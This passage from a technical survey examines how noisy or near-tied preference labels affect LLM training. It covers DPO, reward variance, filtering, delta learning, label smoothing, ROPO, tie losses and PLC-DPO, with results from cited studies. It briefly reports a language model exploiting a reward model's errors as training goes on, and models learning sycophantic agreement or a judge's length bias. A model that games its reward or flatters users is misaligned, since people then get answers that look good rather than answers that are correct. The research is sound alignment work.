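Their theory similarly implies that the number of examples needed to stay accurate grows at least in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the flip rate. This expression is 64 times larger at a flip rate of 0.45 than at 0.10. The number of examples needed also grows when the examples are less separated. Separation here means how different responses look to a model, so two equally good responses can still be well separated. But if near-tied responses also have similar representations, which seems likely for many on-policy pairs, they would be both easier to mislabel and harder to learn from when mislabelled.

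A small difference in quality between responses can itself slow training, even without added noise. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this on image generators, using a reward model to score the images for each prompt. DPO improved the generators fastest when trained on the pairs with the largest score gaps, slowest on those with the smallest, and at a rate in between on all pairs together. The reward model may rank images unreliably when the gaps are small, so wrong labels could still explain part of the slow progress.

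Training can benefit when the rejected response is fairly similar to the preferred one. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) varied the sampling temperature over three rounds of language model training. Lowering it somewhat made the rejected responses more like the preferred ones, and the trained model improved. Lowering it further made the two indistinguishable and harmed training. A nearly correct rejected response can isolate what the model needs to change, if the label is correct.

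### Scores that barely separate the samples

Many developers use policy gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimization, to train on a reward model's scores rather than preference labels. The model being trained writes several responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Two nearly equal scores provide almost no training signal, whereas a DPO label has the same initial weight however small the gap between the responses.

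Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this using reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary among a model's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two samples, so halving the typical gap cuts it to a quarter. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

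(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a quarter therefore raises this minimum time by about 60%. The result doesn't depend on accuracy, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still train a model very slowly if its scores are almost equal.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models. A separate, high-quality reward model served as the ground truth. The researchers varied how much of each reward model's training data came from the language model's own samples. They also made one artificial reward model that kept the ground-truth ranking but squeezed the scores together. All the scores were on a common scale.

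| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own samples | Accuracy on off-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own samples | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half own samples, half off-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on off-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

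The reward model with squeezed scores improved the language model more slowly than the less accurate ones, even when improvement was measured by the ground truth. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model could also work better than training on the ground truth. After one epoch, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own samples. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the artificial one, so their exact values matter little.

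Accuracy still matters, particularly over longer training. With an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall as the language model exploited the reward model's errors. Variance and accuracy combined were the best predictor of early improvement, with a correlation of 0.94.

In the accuracy columns, the reward model trained on off-policy data was right on 76.2% of pairs like those it had learned from, but on only 58.7% of on-policy pairs, which the language model itself generated. The ground-truth model supplied all the labels, so noisy human votes can't explain the drop. Training the reward model on the language model's own samples raised accuracy on them to only 66.0%.

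Close responses also limit how much there is to gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model response quality as normally distributed with standard deviation s. They prove that, for M comparisons, the average gain in quality is at most

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K limits how far training may move the model from its starting point and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. If K isn't the limit and p is 1%, going from 300,000 comparisons to three million raises the maximum gain by only about 12%. Halving the spread s halves it.

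The same upper limit holds when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model instead of always being right, but the guaranteed gain then depends on the size of the noise relative to s. As a model's answers converge in quality, the possible gain shrinks and the labels become noisier relative to the remaining differences. Random mistakes on these pairs do little damage because the two responses are nearly equally good. A judge's consistent preferences can do more damage, since the theory allows a model's length or style to change while its quality stays the same.

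## Training methods that drop, widen or model near ties

Developers have three main ways to deal with unreliable labels on close pairs. They can drop the pairs, build new ones with a wider gap in quality, or keep the close pairs and change the loss function so that doubtful labels have less effect. Each approach limits the harm from random errors on near ties. A judge's consistent biases are harder to remove, and some of these methods strengthen them.

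### Filtering by the judge's margin or consistency

A margin filter keeps a pair only if the judge or reward model scores the two responses far enough apart. In the earlier example where 70% of the pairs were close, dropping them would raise the judge's agreement with human raters from 67% to 95%. The developer loses little, because a model learns little from comparing two equally good responses.

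But the margin only measures how far apart one judge scores the responses. In the RM-Bench example about Schrödinger's cat, the two scores were almost equal, so a margin filter would drop that hard pair as if it were a near tie. Judges also disagree about which pairs are close. *Less is More* (2025) built pairs with the widest possible margin under one strong reward model, and found that they could still be ambiguous under another with a similar RewardBench score.

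A consistency filter keeps a pair only if the judge picks the same response in both orders, which removes pairs decided by position bias. It is less effective on hard pairs. On JudgeBench, 31% to 40% of the verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped were wrong. The filter also keeps pairs decided by a preference for longer responses.

### Disagreement about which pairs to keep

Two filtering studies from 2025 recommend keeping different pairs, partly because they measure different things. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, start from two rules that earlier work had supported. One keeps pairs with a large margin under a reward model. The other keeps pairs with a small margin under the model that is about to be trained, since it has the most left to learn from them. This second margin compares how probable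 the model finds each response, per token. The two rules often conflict, so Huang and colleagues combine them:

alignment potential = |reward model's margin| − |trained model's margin|

The absolute values are meant to guard against wrong labels. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2, while the model to be trained favoured the correct one by 5.5. With signed margins, the pair would score 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, almost seven times the average, and would seem very valuable for training. With absolute values, it scores 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the same subtraction also discards pairs on which the reward model is right and the other model is confidently wrong, even though those pairs could be the most useful for training it.

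Huang and colleagues kept the top 40% of pairs under each rule, about 24,000, and trained two chatbots on them. Both chatbots did best when the combined score selected the pairs. They scored 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40% on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for dropping "difficult" pairs, meaning pairs that are hard for the model to learn, not pairs that are close in quality. They use DPO to train a copy of the model on half of the data, then compute its loss on each pair in the other half. The loss is 0.69 when the copy has no preference and higher when it prefers the rejected response. They average each pair's loss over three random splits and keep the pairs with the lowest averages.

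The results were large on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of prompts with AI-labelled responses. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Labels reversed where a reward model finds them wrong | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Label smoothing, assuming 40% of labels are wrong | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| DPO on the easiest half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

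(The figures for DPO on all pairs come from another study, but runs by Gao and colleagues themselves point the same way.)

They conclude that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity and aren't necessarily mislabelled. As evidence, they report that reversing the labels of the most difficult 40% of a smaller dataset didn't help. This rules out a set of mostly wrong labels but not near ties, because an arbitrary label is still arbitrary when reversed. The better evidence for their view is that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. If difficult pairs were all near ties with arbitrary labels, a larger model would have nothing more to learn from them. The difficult half is probably a mixture of near ties, wrong labels and real distinctions that a small model can't learn.

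A pair can satisfy both filters, because Huang and colleagues prefer pairs that the model doesn't separate before training, while Gao and colleagues prefer pairs that it gets right after training on similar ones. By contrast, *HPS* (2025), short for hard preference sampling, concentrates its loss on the rejected response whose reward is closest to that of the preferred one. This gives the most weight to the comparisons on which a judge's label is least reliable, so the method depends heavily on good labels.

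### Choosing the best and worst of many samples

A developer can sample many responses to each prompt and pair the one the judge scores highest with the one it scores lowest, instead of discarding close pairs. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses differ by an average of 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for two random responses.

The true quality gap grows by the same factor but starts smaller, because the judge's scores are noisy. In the best-of-n study, GPT-5's scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 with the reference scores. If quality is also normally distributed, a judge whose scores correlate with quality at that level labels a random pair correctly about 59% of the time. For the responses it scores highest and lowest out of eight, this rises to about 71%, which still leaves more than a quarter of the pairs mislabeled.

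The same selection widens the gap in everything else that influences the scores. If the judge favours length, the length gap between the chosen and rejected responses will be 2.5 times as large as in random pairs. Widening therefore reduces random errors without reducing the bias, and training on the wider pairs can teach the model the bias faster.

### Delta learning

Another way to widen the gap, which requires no judge, is to pair a stronger model's response with a weaker model's and label the stronger model's as preferred. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) do this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could have written a better one than either.

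A small experiment shows how this can work. They defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average, and they trained it on answers with fewer:

| Training data | Headings per answer after training |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Answers with 3 headings, to imitate | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
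| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it far beyond both responses in the direction in which they differed. Almost nothing changed in the last row, where there was no gap. The 81 headings are also a reason for caution, because DPO would extrapolate an unwanted difference just as readily.

In the main test, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3, an openly documented project. The project's own preference data used responses from much larger models, which GPT-4o judged at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers replaced this data with pairs in which the preferred response came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Training on the new pairs raised the model's average across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When GPT-4o relabelled the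 new pairs, it agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. For pairs this far apart, using GPT-4o's labels therefore did not improve the average.

Pairing seven Qwen models in every combination gave 21 datasets, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's results improved as the average score gap between paired responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training it to prefer responses from the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, to those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse than before. In those two cases, both responses were much better than its own, and training lowered the probability it gave to both.

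### OLMo 3 and a challenge to single pairs

The open model OLMo 3 was trained with delta learning. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers first tried to modernise OLMo 2's AI-judged preference data by having better models write the responses, but this brought no improvement. The better models probably produced responses that were harder to tell apart, as better chatbots did for Llama 2's annotators. When the developers instead selected judged pairs with a large gap between the two responses, the new data clearly beat the old.

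The developers also made delta-learning pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the original pairs preferred Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's. The judged pairs and the delta-learning pairs improved different benchmarks, so the developers combined them. Before filtering, both sets were biased toward longer responses. The preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. The 2026 study's title points to another risk, that a model can learn to agree with users from pairs unrelated to agreement.

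Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, dispute that a single pair of models can replace a judge. If the same model always writes the preferred response, anything characteristic of its style predicts the label. Suppose the stronger model uses some feature in a share p of its responses and the weaker one in a share q. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

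½ + ½ × |p − q|

Suppose the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%. A judge that always picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, would pick the stronger model's response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower this figure.

Curci and colleagues tested the effect on training using a preference dataset with responses from many models, ranked by an AI judge. They then replaced those responses with ones from a single pair of models, and repeated this for several pairs. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on four benchmarks when trained on the original data, but lost an average of 0.1 points when trained on the single-pair data. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's on 82% of prompts, while the preferred response in the original data was longer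 on 55%. For one pair, a simple classifier that looked only at formatting could perfectly separate the two models' maths answers.

This conflicts with the findings of Geng and colleagues, who used single pairs to match the results of judged data on two different models. Curci and colleagues used other generators and mostly smaller or older models, which may explain part of the conflict. Their evidence that style caused the failure is also indirect, because they treat the quality gap as equal in both datasets, but new responses change quality as well as style. Their best test used a mix of nine generators, still without a judge. It improved the average for three of four trained models, with the gain for Gemma 2 2B rising from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but the results remained well below those from judged data. More varied generators therefore help, but most of the difference has another cause, perhaps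 the judge's labels or better original responses.

### What wide pairs leave out

When one response in a training pair is much better than the other, the worse one mostly contains mistakes that the model being trained no longer makes. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot learns little from seeing a coherent answer preferred to a muddled one from a model a tenth of its size. The choices it still gets wrong, such as whether a fluent proof has a gap in step four, are in pairs closer in quality.

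The theory by Geng and colleagues contains a version of this cost. They analyse a simple classifier, the student, that learns from a better and a worse teacher. Each has a similarity to the ideal classifier, which is 1 for a perfect one. The useful part of the training signal is

(better teacher's similarity − worse teacher's similarity) × (1 − student's similarity²)

For a student at 0.5, the second factor is 0.75. At 0.95 it is about 0.10, so the same two teachers provide about an eighth as much useful signal. A language model is far more complicated, but the plateau at 0.55 points and the earlier experiment, in which moderately similar rejected responses worked best, also suggest that widening has a limited benefit. A developer can start with wide pairs, but training a strong model eventually requires correct labels on close ones.

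### Label smoothing and one fixed error rate

The third approach keeps the close pairs and builds doubt into the loss. Label smoothing assumes that every label is wrong with the same probability e. With m as the DPO margin in favour of the labelled response,

loss = (1 − e) × (−log σ(m)) + e × (−log σ(−m))

The first term is the usual DPO loss, and the second is the loss for the reverse label. Together they raise m only until σ(m) reaches 1 − e, as in the earlier derivation for flipped labels, whereas plain DPO would keep raising it indefinitely. At e = 0.1, training on a pair stops once the model gives the labelled response an implied 90% probability of being better.

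Label smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't correct wrong labels. If 25% of labels are wrong, plain DPO, averaged over right and wrong labels, settles at a 75% probability that the better response is preferred. Smoothing with e = 0.25 lowers that to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%.

A single error rate e is also inaccurate when errors cluster on near ties. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with 2% of labels wrong, and half are near ties, with 45% wrong. The average error rate is 23.5%, so setting e to that value trains the model to 76.5% confidence in every label. That is too low for the clear pairs, where 98% of labels are right, and too high for the near ties, where 55% are. Im and Li describe an alternative in which a label is right with probability σ(gap / ω), where gap is the difference in quality between the two responses and ω sets how noisy the rater is. With ω = 1, this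 is the Bradley–Terry model. Using this approach in training requires an estimate of each pair's gap.

Smoothing has helped little in practice. It made almost no difference in the comparison by Gao and colleagues. In a later test in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with smoothing did worse than one trained with plain DPO on six of seven prompt sets.

Nishimori and colleagues avoid choosing e by changing the shape of the loss. They use losses for which loss(m) + loss(−m) is always the same constant K. If a share f of the labels is wrong, the expected loss becomes

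(1 − 2f) × loss(m) + f × K

Wrong labels make this loss flatter but don't move its minimum. If f is the probability that a pair's label is wrong, a pair keeps 10% of its slope at f = 0.45 and 96% at f = 0.02. Near ties are mislabeled more often, so they automatically count for less on average. If f exceeds one half, as it can when a biased judge compares close responses, the slope changes sign and the model learns the wrong preference. The analysis leaves out ties.

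### ROPO

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, uses the trained model's own opinion to decide which labels to doubt. It reduces the extra weight that DPO gives to labels the model disagrees with. If p is the model's implied probability that the label is right, the weight is

4α / (1 + α)² × (1 − p) × (1 + αp)

where α controls how strongly ROPO discounts labels that the model contradicts. This is the effect at α = 14:

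| p | DPO weight | ROPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

When the model favours the better response by 9 to 1, a wrong label gets 9 times the weight of a correct one under DPO but only 1.6 times under ROPO. ROPO helps less with near ties. As the middle row shows, it gives almost the maximum weight to a pair on which the model has no preference, so it protects against reversed labels much more than against arbitrary ones.

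ROPO also drops the pairs with the highest loss partway through training and generates new responses for some of the dropped prompts. Liang and colleagues prove that the ordinary DPO loss works poorly for this filtering when the two responses are close in quality. If 30% of labels are wrong and people prefer the better response 60% of the time, the model's probabilities must be within four percentage points of their final values before a correctly labelled pair is sure to have a lower loss than a wrongly labelled one. If people prefer the better response only 55% of the time, the probabilities must be within two points. ROPO's own loss separates correct labels from wrong ones better, and its win rate fell by at most 4% when Liang and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels.

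ROPO can do harm when the labels are already good. In tests by Cho and colleagues, it beat plain DPO in 59.6% of comparisons after training on UltraFeedback, but in only 34.6% after training on another dataset with fairly clean labels.

### Ties as a third outcome

Smoothing and ROPO still assume that one response is better. A loss with a tie outcome drops that assumption. One version moves the Bradley–Terry formula by a cutoff c:

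P(A wins) = σ(m − c)

P(B wins) = σ(−m − c)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Here m is the DPO margin in favour of A, and training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded outcome.

A tie label now pushes m with strength 1 − σ(m + c) − σ(m − c). This is zero at m = 0, so training leaves the pair alone. At m = 2, with c = 0.5, it is −0.74, which pulls m strongly back towards zero. If the model has started to favour longer answers, it will be corrected by ties between long and short answers, which a filter would have discarded. The developer can also record a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses, instead of inventing a winner.

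However, a tie label must mean that the two responses are about equally good. If a judge calls a tie because it can't find the mistake in one response, training on that label teaches the model that a right and a wrong answer are equally good. A tie label is also misleading when people are evenly split between strong, opposite preferences, because few of them think the responses are equal.

### PLC-DPO: right, reversed or tied

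PLC-DPO, released in August 2026, doesn't need tie labels. It estimates for each pair how likely it is that the label is right, reversed or a tie, and it starts from the model's current DPO margin. It subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a standardised margin z. Three scores follow:

right = log(prior) + z / τ₁

reversed = log(prior) − z / τ₁

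tie = log(prior) − |z| / τ₂

Each case has its own prior, and the constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how quickly the evidence counts. The method turns the scores into three weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix three losses: the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for the reverse label, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins with plain DPO because the margins mean little at first, and later returns towards it on pairs where no case stands out.

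Cho and colleagues tested this by replacing 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. They measured each method's win rate against plain DPO trained on the same data, averaged over three sets of prompts, with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model choosing the winners. A score of 50 would mean a method was no better than DPO. PLC-DPO scored 68.5, against 51.6 for RE-PO, which allows only for right and reversed labels. Much of that lead existed without the added ties, when PLC-DPO scored 58.3 and RE-PO 46.8. The rise from 58.3 to 68.5 also doesn't mean that PLC-DPO improved, since the DPO model it was compared with was trained on worse data.

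The reward model may also overstate how well PLC-DPO performs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and no added ties, PLC-DPO's win rate on one set of prompts was 61%, compared with 77% under the reward model.

PLC-DPO is much worse at recognising ties than the 68.5 suggests. On MultiPref, its average tie weight was 0.081 when the human raters were unanimous, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most called a tie. These weights are in the right order, but even when most raters called a tie, the tie case got only a tenth of the total weight.

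The formulas help explain this. When z is zero, the evidence terms vanish and the weights equal the priors, so a small prior for ties keeps the tie weight small. Also, z is zero when a pair's margin is average, not when the margin is zero. Once training has made the average positive, a pair with a margin of zero, where the model rates both responses equally, has a negative z, which counts as evidence for a reversed label. The added ties fit this explanation. In a model trained on the unaltered data, they had an average tie weight of 0.094, against 0.084 for ordinary pairs, and an average reversed-label weight of 0.194, against 0.127.

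That can still help, because the losses for a label and its reverse partly cancel. PLC-DPO seems to handle ties mostly by allowing for the possibility that the label is reversed. In a test with a smaller model, removing the tie case lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversed case lowered it to 51.6%.

### A hard pair that the judge gets wrong

Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question of how many times the hands of a clock are at right angles in 24 hours, and prefers a smooth wrong answer, 48, to the correct one, 44. If it does so by a wide margin and in both orders, the pair passes both filters. Sampling more responses gives the judge more fluent versions of 48 to choose from. Delta learning labels the stronger model's response as better without using the judge, but that label is also wrong whenever the stronger model answers 48 and the weaker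 one 44. Label smoothing with e = 0.1 still trains the model towards an implied 90% probability that 48 is better. Adding a tie outcome has no effect because the judge didn't call a tie.

ROPO and PLC-DPO can counter the judge's wrong label if the model being trained already favours 44. If the model makes the same mistake as the judge, both methods treat the label as correct. They can also make training worse when the judge is right and the model is confidently wrong. ROPO then gives the correct label less weight than DPO would, and PLC-DPO may train the model towards the opposite preference. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can be misleading when the model makes systematic errors.

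None of these methods can recover 44 if both the judge and the model treat 48 as the answer, because the training data doesn't indicate which number is correct. A reference answer or a short program that counts the right angles would change the label.
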